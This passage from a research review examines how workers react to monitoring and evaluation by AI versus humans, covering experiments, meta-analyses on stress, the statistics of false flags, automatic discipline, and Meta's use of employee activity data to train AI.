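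The matches with and without review came mostly from different years and partly from different tournaments, so umpiring could have changed for other reasons. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appear in both periods, the shift toward "in" calls was about 30% smaller and no longer statistically significant. But they found that umpires became more likely to call close balls in after having an "out" call reversed earlier in the same match. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because players decide which calls to challenge. A tennis official also told them that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in.

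An employer that judges such a system only by the number of errors could miss this shift. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in umpires' behavior reduces the system's value if an uncorrected wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call. In other jobs, the error that causes the worker less trouble may well be the more harmful one.

Umpires might have reacted the same way to a panel of human reviewers with slow-motion video. Almog and colleagues point out that they can't tell from their data whether umpires were responding to an algorithm or to review in general.

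## Experiments comparing AI and human evaluators

To separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of being reviewed at all, researchers must keep the work and the stakes the same and change only the reviewer. Several recent experiments try to do this with students, online workers or survey respondents. Like the freelance trials, they mainly measure first reactions.

### Captions for ChatGPT or a graduate student

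For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog and colleagues paid 208 American online workers in November 2024 to caption 20 pictures of everyday scenes. They told a random half that ChatGPT would grade the captions and told the rest that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Workers earned $8, plus $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture among workers with the same kind of grader. This fixed the number of bonuses, so workers had nothing to gain from a lenient grader.

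ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded every caption on how interesting, effortful and accurate it was, whichever grader the writer had expected.

| | Workers expecting ChatGPT | Workers expecting a student |
|---|---|---|
| Average caption length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
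| Average grade from the students, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more in less time, but the student graders and ChatGPT disagreed about whether those captions were better. Almog and colleagues resolve this by comparing captions of the same length. Another 100 characters raised a caption's grade by about 1 point from the students and 0.5 from ChatGPT. Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote 22 more characters, which should have raised their grades from the students by 0.22 points. Those grades were only 0.10 points higher, so the captions were about 0.12 points worse than their length would suggest. The same calculation for ChatGPT's grades gives a shortfall of 0.38 points. In the published estimates, quality at a given length was 12% to 21% of a standard deviation lower when workers expected ChatGPT, a statistically significant difference.

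It is less clear whether an employer should mind. An archive that wants detailed, searchable captions might prefer the longer ones, as the students did overall.

The comparison at equal length is also weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment, because the choice of grader affected caption length. Suppose careful workers write 250 characters for anyone, while careless workers write 200 for a student and 250 for ChatGPT. The 250-character captions for a student would all come from careful workers, but those for ChatGPT would come from both groups and look worse on average, even if no worker wrote worse for ChatGPT than for a student.

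Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day's work on a script. The three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. That is about 0.3 cents a caption for ChatGPT and $1.56 for the students. But an employer could have one student read a tenth of the captions for about $216, and the fundraising company's experiment suggests that a sample of that size can deter most cheating.

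The AI grader was GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model but now an old one. When the researchers asked it to grade all three qualities at once, it sometimes gave them identical grades with the same justification, so they had to ask about each one separately. A current model would presumably grade better, but workers saw no grades while writing, so they were reacting to their beliefs about ChatGPT rather than its performance. Those beliefs may also have changed since 2024.

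Some of those beliefs were probably wrong. Almog and colleagues suspect that workers kept their captions short for the students because they expected people to prefer concise, polished writing, but length raised the students' grades twice as much as it raised ChatGPT's. Workers also said they would be happier about a high score from a person than from ChatGPT, with average happiness ratings of 4.41 and 4.09 out of 5, so they may take more care when a person grades them.

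### Hiding the use of AI from a human evaluator

Almog and colleagues used pasted text as a sign that a worker had used an outside tool, such as ChatGPT. Pasting nearly doubled when workers expected an AI grader. But 26 workers, who each pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions, did more than 70% of all the pasting. The increase therefore depends heavily on how those 26 workers were divided between the groups. The published significance test appears to treat all 4,160 captions as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

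Outside tools don't explain the lower quality, since the students gave pasted captions higher grades. Workers may have expected a person to disapprove of help from AI.

Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested a similar worry by hiring 450 American freelancers on Upwork. Each one sorted 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, clock or truck. After choosing, they saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. They were right about 55% of the time on their own.

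A human resources specialist would score the freelancers, and about 30% would get an offer to repeat the job for $20 instead of $10. Almog told a randomly chosen third of the freelancers that the specialist would see only their accuracy, and told the rest that the specialist would also see how often they switched to the AI's answer.

Visibility reduced switching from 30.5% of pictures to 26.2%, and accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. The freelancers lost about six correct answers for every ten switches they avoided, and they did not make up for this by choosing more carefully when to trust the AI.

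Almog explains the result with a simple model. Let p be the worker's confidence in their own answer and κ the chance that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches when p is below κ. If the evaluator penalizes each switch by λ, measured in correct answers, the worker switches only when

p < κ − λ

Freelancers who later rated one another's records penalized switching, even though a bonus gave them a reason to care only about accuracy. One switch lowered a rating by about 36% as much as a correct answer raised it. If freelancers expected the specialist to judge them the same way, the confidence below which they would switch to the AI's answer would fall from 0.85 to 0.85 − 0.36 = 0.49. A freelancer who was 60% sure would then keep their own answer, even though the AI's was more likely to be right.

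The worry persisted even though Almog told all the freelancers that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they would be if they did the same AI-assisted job again. Almog also told half of those whose switching was visible that the specialist knew about their strong track records, but this made no difference.

This experiment shows that collecting one more piece of data about workers can make their work worse. An employer that pays for AI tools and then records who uses them could get less out of the tools, even if it promises to judge staff only on results. The evaluator was always a person, so the result doesn't show how people react to an AI evaluator.

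### Targets imposed by a person or an algorithm

The caption writers' grader only judged finished work. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) studied control imposed before the work began, using 244 pairs of participants, nearly all students. One member of each pair, the agent, had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 sliders to the middle of a scale. Each correct slider earned both the agent and the other member, the principal, 12 points, or 6 euro cents.

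In some rounds, the agent also had to complete a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, or earn nothing. For about half of the pairs, the principal decided before each of the five rounds whether to impose the minimum. For the others, an algorithm decided on the principal's behalf. The algorithm was a coin toss, but participants didn't know that.

Agents placed more sliders when a principal imposed the minimum than when the principal left them free, but the minimum made no difference when the algorithm decided. This is weak evidence of an advantage for human managers. The difference between the two effects narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers found no effect of any kind in their planned analysis of the first round.

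The advantage comes from the rounds without a minimum, in which agents did somewhat less when a principal had left them free than when the algorithm had. Agents who faced a minimum did about equally well whether a principal or the algorithm had imposed it. Perhaps agents took a principal's choice to leave them free as permission to relax. Principals also chose whom to control, whereas the algorithm chose at random, so the agents whom principals left free may have been different to begin with.

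Control reduced agents' trust in the principal. After the slider task, each agent received 100 points and could send any number to the principal. The researchers tripled whatever the agent sent, and the principal could then return some or keep it all. Agents who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, though those who did send points sent about as many as other agents. The effect did not clearly differ between control by a principal and control by the algorithm, even though a principal with an algorithm had no say in its decisions. If the same is true at work, an employer can't avoid losing workers' trust by leaving unpopular decisions to software.

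### Criticism from a simulated AI

In two experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), participants performed worse under AI monitoring than under human monitoring. Participants recruited at an American university met in groups on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park, while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The AI was only a Zoom account with that name. After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Participants then had five minutes to work alone on attractions for their favorite park.

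The first of these experiments had 157 students. Those monitored by the supposed AI came up with an average of 6.1 attractions, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 31% of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group.

In the earlier experiment, the assistant joined the students briefly to deliver the message aloud, while the AI feed stayed in the room and delivered it in writing. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, giving both groups a written message and a silent feed that stayed in the room throughout. A smaller gap in ideas remained, with 6.2 under AI and 7.7 under the assistant. Complaints fell to 12% under AI and zero under the assistant.

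One student in the first experiment complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". The complaint was fair, because the criticism was scripted and came no matter how many ideas the group had produced. The human assistant's criticism was no better founded but drew fewer complaints. The experiment may therefore be most relevant to crude systems that flag people with little regard for what they are doing. People might react better to software that recognized when a group was productive.

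Participants in the repeat experiment also rated their autonomy lower under the AI (3.9 on a seven-point scale) than under the assistant (4.6). Those who felt less autonomy complained more but didn't produce fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that unease or trouble concentrating may explain the drop in performance instead, in which case it wasn't deliberate resistance.

### Why output fell in one study but not in the others

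People evaluated by an AI rather than a human wrote longer captions, placed about as many sliders and came up with fewer theme-park attractions. Differences in pay could explain much of this. Participants could win a dollar for each caption and earned a few cents for each slider, so anyone who slacked off out of annoyance would have lost money. The theme-park participants got course credit or a gift card regardless of how many ideas they had. They were working out of goodwill or interest, the kind of effort Frey expected control to crowd out.

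The tasks also differed. Dragging a slider takes little thought, while inventing a ride is harder when a worker is distracted or upset. In the lacrosse experiment on Mechanical Turk, an automatic check likewise did the most harm on the hardest pictures. Captions are in between, because a worker can easily add words without adding anything interesting. If workers expected ChatGPT to reward length more than polish, the multitasking model would predict longer and less polished captions.

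The theme-park participants had also just received criticism, whereas the caption writers got no feedback from their grader. An experiment could separate these explanations by paying some theme-park participants for each idea and leaving out the critical message for others. The trials of AI review of police footage don't help here, because they compared AI feedback with no feedback rather than with feedback from a person who had watched the same recordings.

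### What people say about AI monitoring

Schlund and Zitek also asked 107 people to recall one occasion when an AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. People remembered having less autonomy under the AI and a stronger desire to resist, for example by gaming the system. But the two occasions could have differed in many other ways. For example, someone might have compared an online exam that flagged every glance away from the screen with a friendly annual review.

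A better comparison comes from an experiment in which 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. The researchers randomly varied whether an algorithm or a person would analyze a sample of their calls, and whether the purpose was to evaluate their performance or to give them feedback to help them develop. The table shows how strongly they expected to want to quit, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
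|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Development | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people expected to want to quit slightly more under the algorithm. When the purpose was development, the difference reversed. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the change between the two purposes was. Feelings of autonomy followed the same pattern, and were clearly lower under the algorithm only when the purpose was evaluation.

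The purpose of the monitoring affected people's intention to quit more than whether an algorithm or a person was listening. Changing the algorithm's purpose from evaluation to development reduced the intention to quit by 0.86 points, about three times the 0.28-point gap between the algorithm and the person when both were evaluating. But an employer can't get this benefit just by relabeling the system. Schlund and Zitek warn of a backlash if a company presents monitoring as developmental and then uses it to evaluate staff.

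These studies took place before the release of ChatGPT, when fewer people had used a capable AI system. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) reports a more recent vignette experiment, in which people judge randomly varied descriptions of a situation they are not in. In October and November 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a new safety system. The system would watch continuously for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and recommend actions such as taking a break. The versions differed only in whether trained supervisors, AI or both did the monitoring.

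Respondents judged the worker's job before and after reading about the system. Compared with human monitoring, AI monitoring lowered their ratings of the worker's satisfaction by 0.15 standard deviations, the job's meaning by 0.11 and its social value by 0.10. These differences are small, since 0.15 standard deviations is roughly a sixth of a point on the seven-point scale. The drop in social value is odd because the worker was making the same products as before. Nikolova suggests that respondents didn't distinguish sharply between a job's social value and its meaning.

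Respondents rated AI about 0.4 standard deviations lower than human supervisors on respect for workers' dignity, and slightly lower still on privacy. But they thought it would be about as effective, and they didn't think the worker deserved higher pay for being subject to it.

Adding human supervisors to the AI system hardly helped. The combined system reduced satisfaction by 0.12 standard deviations and did about as badly as AI alone on meaning, dignity and privacy. Nikolova had expected their involvement to soften the reaction. Keeping a supervisor involved may improve decisions, but this experiment gives little reason to expect staff to like the system more.

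The respondents were guessing how someone else would feel about a hypothetical job. Their average age was about 55, and only about half were working, although excluding those over 66 didn't change the results much. A factory worker who has seen an AI system stop a dangerous machine might judge it differently.

### Why some people prefer an algorithm

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found that people would rather have an algorithm track them than have a person do it. They offered 117 students two versions of an app that would track their behavior during a practice test and text them feedback, one run by an algorithm and the other involving a human analyst. The students believed they would use their chosen version later that week, and about 79% chose the algorithm.

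In another experiment, 215 business students considered two job offers from companies that used badges to track employees' social interactions. They rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.5 out of 7 if an algorithm handled the data and 2.7 if an analyst did. With the algorithm, they also expected to worry less about other people's opinions of them, which Raveendhran and Fast think explains the preference. In a follow-up that added a company without tracking, people preferred that company to the other two.

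Purpose doesn't seem to explain the conflicting results in Schlund and Zitek, although the test app offered feedback and not discipline. Raveendhran and Fast also varied the purpose among 1,101 employed Americans, and the preference for an algorithm remained even when the employer would use the data to make decisions about workers.

The experiments also differ in the person's role. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, a machine collected the data in both versions, and in the human version an analyst also looked at it. In Schlund and Zitek's laboratory experiments, the AI replaced the person. People may dislike both losing a human judge who might understand them and having a stranger look through records of their conversations. Nikolova's results support only the first half of this explanation, since replacing supervisors with AI made the job seem worse, but adding supervisors to the AI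 made little difference.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), a study of dishonesty, recommends clear rules and procedures so that people see electronic monitoring as replacing human monitoring rather than intensifying it. Persuading them of this will be difficult if the software monitors more than a supervisor could.

### When opinions and behavior disagree

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling asked agents how motivated they felt with and without a minimum. When the principal decided, agents rated their motivation at 3.4 out of 5 with a minimum and 4.0 without one. When the algorithm decided, they rated it 3.8 either way. Yet agents did more in the slider task when a principal controlled them. A survey alone would have suggested that control by a person reduces effort and that control by an algorithm is harmless.

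People may have described how control felt rather than how it affected their work. A minimum can be unpleasant and still make someone concentrate, especially if missing it means earning nothing. The agents also answered for both situations after the task, so they may have been reporting a general dislike of bossy people.

A 2024 experiment on Mechanical Turk found a similar gap between opinions and experience. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), workers under AI and human management did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or commitment to future work. But people surveyed in the same study strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI.

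Opinions sometimes predict behavior. In Schlund and Zitek's laboratory experiments, the groups that complained more also produced less. But intentions to quit an imaginary sales job are weak evidence about resignations, because quitting an imaginary job has no consequences. Disapproval could still influence which jobs people apply for or whether they sign a petition against monitoring, and a short paid task can't measure either.

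## Surveys and pooled studies of stress, satisfaction and health

Most claims that monitoring harms workers rest on surveys of people in ordinary jobs and on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In two meta-analyses from 2022, monitored people were slightly more stressed than others and performed about equally well. It is much less certain that monitoring causes the stress.

### What the meta-analyses found

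In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 separate samples from 63 studies. They report each result as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no link.

The last column converts each correlation into roughly how many times out of 100 a randomly chosen monitored person would score higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored person. The conversion assumes that the two groups are equal in size and that their scores follow a bell curve. With no correlation, the number would be 50.

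| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval | Samples from laboratories | Monitored person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 13 of 34 | 56 times in 100 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 | 5 of 16 | 44 times in 100 |
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 24 of 32 | 50 times in 100 |
| Counterproductive behavior | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 1 of 11 | 55 times in 100 |

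Nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments, but only three of the workplace studies were. At most 16 of the 34 samples on stress therefore come from experiments. The laboratory samples are also small, together including only 651 of the 8,194 people.

The pooled studies found no link between monitoring and performance, which is compatible with the large gains in Nairobi and Liberia. Employers there had seen very little of the work before monitoring, whereas most of the pooled studies took place in laboratories or call centers. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with both the quantity and the quality of work, so there is no sign of the trade-off between them that the multitasking model predicts, though many laboratory tasks are too simple to involve one.

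Counterproductive behavior includes browsing the web on work time and breaking the employer's rules. Siegel and colleagues think some workers may misbehave to retaliate against an employer who distrusts them, which is close to Frey's theory. But misconduct may also lead to monitoring, since a firm with a theft problem has more reason to buy cameras. Monitoring reduced misconduct at the fundraising company and in the restaurants, where the comparisons were better.

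The other meta-analysis, by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covers more than 23,000 people. Scientific American reports that it found no correlation between monitoring and performance, and that every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. An earlier draft, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), covers 17,512 people. It found a correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress, so in a random pair of one monitored and one unmonitored worker, the monitored worker would be more stressed about 61 times in 100. Monitoring had a statistically significant correlation with performance on the assigned task alone (0.11), but not with overall performance (0.05).

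The draft's figure for stress is higher partly because it includes a correction for imprecise questionnaires. Without that correction, it would be 0.17. The two teams also chose different studies. For this estimate, Ravid and colleagues used only studies with an unmonitored comparison group, whereas Siegel and colleagues also included surveys that asked workers how much monitoring they experienced.

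### Whether a small correlation matters

Even a small shift in average stress can noticeably change the number of workers with very high stress. If 20 of every 100 unmonitored workers had a worrying level of stress, a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress would mean that about 27 of every 100 monitored workers had that level.

Siegel and colleagues argue that small effects could have severe consequences for people who are monitored for many hours a day over several years. That could be true, but many of the workers in the field studies had presumably been monitored for some time already. The correlation already includes any stress that had built up by then, so multiplying the correlation by years of exposure would count some of the harm twice.

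Siegel and colleagues also estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and stress varies widely between studies, with a standard deviation of 0.18 around the average of 0.11. If it follows a bell curve, monitored people are less stressed than unmonitored ones in about a quarter of settings.

### Transparency, purpose and feedback

Ravid and colleagues looked for features of monitoring that might explain such differences. In the draft, more transparent monitoring had a correlation of 0.24 with better attitudes to work. This means that, of two workers, the one monitored more transparently would have the better attitude about 64 times in 100. Workers' control over the monitoring was just as strongly correlated with better attitudes. More invasive monitoring was correlated with worse attitudes and, in six samples, with worse performance.

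Only two studies had tested whether transparency reduces stress, too few to pool. Employers therefore have some reason to expect that explaining their monitoring will make staff feel more fairly treated, but not that it will reduce their stress.

The draft also doesn't establish that all monitoring is stressful, because none of the stress studies it pooled examined monitoring for coaching or training, the purpose Burger King gives for its headsets. Its estimate for safety or administrative monitoring was 0.16, but that came from four samples and wasn't statistically significant.

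Siegel and colleagues found that the correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.27 when systems gave workers feedback and −0.02 when they didn't. But all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces. The difference could therefore be mostly due to the setting, which makes it a weak reason for employers to hide monitoring data from staff.

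### The Canadian survey

In *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review of research from several fields, König (2024) also concludes that monitoring is linked to neither better nor worse performance overall, and that it has a small link with strain and a small negative link with job attitudes. König suggests the links may be small because opposite effects cancel out.

In *Private Eyes, They See Your Every Move*, Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) used a survey of 3,508 Canadian workers to measure how much surveillance they perceived at work. Workers who perceived more surveillance also reported more job pressure, less autonomy and more privacy violations. These three problems accounted for the whole link between perceived surveillance and psychological distress.

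The three problems were also associated with lower job satisfaction, but surveillance had a separate, positive association with satisfaction that offset this. Perhaps some workers feel safer under surveillance or think someone notices their good work.

Glavin and colleagues interpret their results as surveillance creating pressure, which then creates distress. The same data could arise if the pressure came first. Say surveillance has a correlation of 0.3 with pressure, and pressure has a correlation of 0.4 with distress. If surveillance causes distress only by creating pressure, its own correlation with distress is

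0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

The correlation would still be 0.12 if surveillance were harmless but employers used more of it in high-pressure jobs, and the pressure caused the distress. In both cases, the correlation disappears once researchers account for pressure, so surveying everyone once can't distinguish between them.

### How harmless monitoring could go with stress

Employers may monitor stressful jobs more. Siegel and colleagues point out that simple, repetitive work is the easiest to monitor and often gives people little autonomy even without monitoring. Suppose an insurer has 500 call-center agents, 40% of them stressed, and 500 back-office staff, 20% of them stressed. If it monitored 400 of the agents and 100 of the back-office staff, and the monitoring had no effect on anyone, about 36% of monitored workers would be stressed, compared with 24% of unmonitored workers.

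| | Monitored | Unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed call-center agents | 160 | 40 |
| Stressed back-office staff | 20 | 80 |
| All stressed workers | 180 of 500 (36%) | 120 of 500 (24%) |

The correlation between monitoring and stress is about 0.13, slightly higher than the average that Siegel and colleagues found. Comparing agents only with other agents would remove the correlation, but real jobs with the same title can also differ in how stressful they are.

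Stressed workers may also notice monitoring more. Someone who fears losing their job may wonder who reads the call logs, while a relaxed colleague may have forgotten that the logs exist. This is a particular problem for surveys that measure perceived surveillance, as the Canadian one did. Researchers could avoid it by using the employer's records of whom it monitors.

Finally, managers may monitor workers who are already in difficulty. In Liberia, managers put GPS trackers on the trucks of drivers with whom they had worse relationships. Anyone who surveyed those drivers could easily have blamed the trackers for tension that was already there.

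Selection can also make monitoring look less harmful than it is. At the Chinese car factory, extra inspections led more workers to quit. If those who quit were the ones who found the inspections most stressful, a survey of the remaining workers would miss them.

König recommends following the same people for several years, which would show whether a worker's stress rose after monitoring began. Researchers would still need a comparison group, as in any before-and-after study.

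### What laboratory experiments rule out

A laboratory experiment addresses all three alternative explanations. Everyone does the same task, the researchers choose at random whom to monitor, and they know who was monitored without having to ask.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation between monitoring and stress of 0.00 in the laboratory samples they pooled (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.10) and 0.16 in the workplace samples (0.10 to 0.23). The intervals barely touch, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

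Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably underestimate the effects of monitoring because the work in them is often not meaningful and has no consequences for pay. In one experiment, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded as many paper airplanes as they could. A camera would probably cause little distress during either task.

But the same gap would appear if the laboratory result were right and the workplace studies overestimated the effect because employers monitor stressful jobs more. The insurer example shows that modest selection of this kind can produce a correlation of this size. Both explanations probably contribute, but the pooled data can't show how much each does.

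A 2025 scenario study gives some support to the view that laboratories are too artificial. According to FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), Mauren Wolff, Cornelia Niessen and colleagues studied how 886 people reacted to descriptions of monitoring systems. People expressed more anxiety about evaluation, and felt a greater invasion of privacy, when managers could see the data. Laboratory experiments lack this pressure, because a student participant has no manager and the researcher has no influence over the student's career. Still, the people in the scenario study were reacting to descriptions, not real systems.

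Laboratory experiments are more informative about performance, because finished work can be counted even when the task is dull. In *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context*, Aiello and Kolb (1995) found that among highly skilled participants in a data-entry experiment, those who were monitored keyed more entries than those who were not. They attribute this to social facilitation, the tendency to do better in front of an audience at tasks one has mastered. The theory predicts that people who find a task difficult will do worse when watched.

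### Evidence on physical health

Claims about health go further than claims about stress, often with less evidence. According to *AI-driven intrusive surveillance and loss of autonomy at work*, Altiorem's summary of a report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), AI monitoring may increase risks to workers' mental wellbeing. The summary also cites the ILO's estimate that psychosocial risks at work, meaning stressful conditions in general, are linked to about 840,000 deaths a year. That estimate doesn't show how many of these deaths, if any, are related to monitoring.

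LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You* describes American data in which workers under more intensive productivity monitoring were more anxious, more likely to need to work at unsafe speeds and more likely to be seriously injured. But warehouses have both more scanners and more heavy lifting than offices do, so monitoring and injuries could be correlated even if monitoring caused no injuries.

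There are also claims of large benefits. According to Scientific American, an Australian mining company found that headbands that track brain waves helped cut fatigue-related accidents to almost zero. Like the figure for Amazon's delivery vans, this one has no comparison group.

Studies with better comparisons offer little evidence on health. Electronic logging did not reduce crashes among small trucking firms, and Utah's vehicle trackers had no clear effect on sick leave. The wellness trials measured blood pressure and cholesterol carefully, but they tested health programs, not work monitoring. Some laboratory studies of monitoring have recorded participants' pulse, but a faster pulse during a short task doesn't mean someone will become ill.

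This leaves the causal case that monitoring harms physical health much weaker than the evidence that monitored workers feel more stressed. The vendors' case that monitoring improves health is also weak. A useful trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in stress as large as the pooled correlation of 0.11, researchers would need to randomize about 640 workers. Injuries are much rarer, so if 3 in 100 workers have a serious injury each year and monitoring raises that to 3.6, a one-year trial would need almost 28,000 workers to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

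Few researchers could recruit that many people, but the largest employers already have that many workers and keep records of their injuries and sick leave. An employer that plans to introduce monitoring one site at a time could randomly choose which sites go first. Randomizing sites would require even more workers than randomizing individuals, but the trial would add little to the cost of the rollout.

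## How far the older results apply to AI monitoring

Until employers run randomized trials of AI monitoring, predictions about it have to rest largely on evidence from older programs. Wellness programs resemble AI monitoring least, and their results are easy to misinterpret.

The warning about selection applies fully whenever firms or workers choose who gets a program. Selection can make an ineffective program look good, as it did at Illinois, or make monitoring look harmful, as it did with Utah's vehicle trackers.

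The lack of health effects is a much poorer guide to what AI monitoring will do. The Illinois program offered a screening and a class or two, which employees could ignore. Monitoring can last all day, speed up work and put jobs at risk, and employees usually can't decline it. It could therefore harm health even though the wellness programs didn't. A camera that gets tired drivers off the road could also prevent injuries that a nutrition class wouldn't. The exception is a wearable that only encourages healthy habits, because that is a wellness program. The Singapore trial of activity trackers gives little reason to expect such a device to lower blood pressure.

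The older monitoring trials are more relevant, but AI systems differ from GPS trackers and inspectors in ways that should change the results.

### Reviewing everything instead of a sample

The fundraising company's experiment suggests that increasing the share of work checked from 10% to 100% should usually have less effect than increasing it from zero to 10%.

Reviewing all of an employee's work instead of a sample should help most with rare misconduct. Suppose a supervisor listens to 5% of calls and always recognizes misconduct. The supervisor has a more than 99% chance of hearing at least one insult from an agent who insults 100 customers a year, but only a 19% chance of hearing a theft by an agent who steals card details four times a year. Software that reviewed every call could make detecting the thefts nearly certain. Trials involving frequent, petty cheating may therefore understate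 what AI could do about rare but serious offenses.

### Judging tone and intent

Most of the older tools recorded facts, such as where a minibus was or whether a teacher was in the photograph. AI systems also judge whether an agent sounded caring or an explanation was good enough. In principle, this should make workers less likely to neglect the parts of their job that are hard to count.

Judgments are less reliable than timestamps. Reviewers often disagreed about grass, and feedback about it didn't make the Kenyan herders more accurate. AI scores for tone will probably improve real quality less than GPS improved working hours, and lead employees to put more effort into raising their scores.

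### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose agents handle 10,000 calls, 1% of which involve misconduct, and an AI system correctly classifies 95% of the bad calls and 95% of the good ones.

| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are correct. The system misclassifies the same proportion of good and bad calls, but there are 99 times as many good calls.

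The flags are still useful for choosing which calls to review. A supervisor who listens to all 590 flagged calls will hear 95 cases of misconduct, compared with about six in 590 calls chosen at random. At ten minutes a call, though, the review takes 98 hours.

The system could also be a strong deterrent. Misconduct raises the chance of a flag from 5% to 95%, and the deterrence formula depends on that difference, not on how common misconduct is. If each flag carried a $20 fine, agents would have a good reason to behave, but 84% of the fines would be for calls on which they had done nothing wrong. An employer that looked only at conduct would miss these wrongful fines and consider the system a success.

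Reducing misconduct would also make the flags less reliable. If misconduct fell by half, the system would flag about 545 calls, and only 9% of them would be real cases.

Vendors and employers rarely publish measured error rates for systems in use, so the 95% is an assumption. If the system were right only 70% of the time, both on cases it should flag and on cases it shouldn't, it would produce 3,040 flags here, and 2% of them would be correct. Vital City described police-stop models with roughly that accuracy.

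Better models can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct, to half at 99% accuracy and 91% at 99.9%. But someone has to decide what counts as correct, and if experienced supervisors disagree about whether the agent was rude on 5% of calls, nobody can show that a model detects rudeness with 99% accuracy. Better models should therefore help most with questions that have a clear answer, such as whether the agent read out a required warning.

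### Automatic discipline

In most of the older trials, the data went to a person who could ignore it. The main exception was the trial in Indian schools. Automatic penalties should make workers react more strongly, because they no longer have to wonder whether anyone reads the data. But the Indian result is encouraging only for measures as reliable as dated photographs.

Less reliable measures produce many false flags. If an agent handles 1,000 calls a month, the 95% accurate system will flag an honest agent about 50 times and an agent who misbehaves on 1% of calls about 59 times. A rule that disciplines anyone with more than 40 flags would punish nearly everyone, so it wouldn't deter misbehavior. A limit of 55 wouldn't be much safer. If the software misheard one honest agent's accent and wrongly flagged 6% of that agent's calls instead of 5%, the agent would get about 60 flags, slightly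 more than the dishonest one.

The European Commission's *Employment*, a guide to EU rules on AI at work, describes an online tutoring platform that suspends tutors for a month if their performance score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks. If low ratings persist, the tutor loses the account permanently. A good tutor whose score falls below 4 in 30% of weeks purely by luck has about a 64% chance of being suspended within a year. A manager might notice if a broken microphone had caused the bad weeks.

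The head of a Los Angeles labor group told Lansing (2026), in an interview for *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, that some dismissed workers have had nobody to appeal to. These cases come from a report the group helped publish, which draws on the experiences of 25 California workers. This is enough to show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

Honest workers therefore have more reason to quit under automatic AI discipline than they did under most of the older systems.

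### When monitoring costs almost nothing

The fundraising company limited its callbacks because each one cost as much as the original call. ChatGPT graded captions for about 0.3 cents each. At that price, employers can profit from smaller improvements, so they will probably monitor many jobs where there is little to improve. The average benefit should then be smaller than in Nairobi or Liberia, where owners and managers had been overlooking a great deal.

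Cheap software also doesn't reduce the cost of workers' reactions to monitoring. Resignations would have made the extra inspections at the Chinese car factory unprofitable even if the inspectors had worked for free.

### Reusing workers' data

Employers can now use monitoring data to train AI as well as to manage people. Meta wanted its Model Capability Initiative, the program behind the petition mentioned earlier, to teach AI models everyday skills such as using dropdown menus. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), employees initially couldn't opt out, and some feared they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 signed the petition. Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time, but they said this didn't go far enough.

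Meta suspended the program after an engineer discovered that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations, so the petition may not have been the reason. The headline of Washenko (2026), *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, also links the pause to that exposure. Meta says participation would be optional if the program returned. It hasn't said whether it used the data to train any models.

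Other companies are looking for similar material. RTÉ's *Why every click you make at work* mentions reports that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs.

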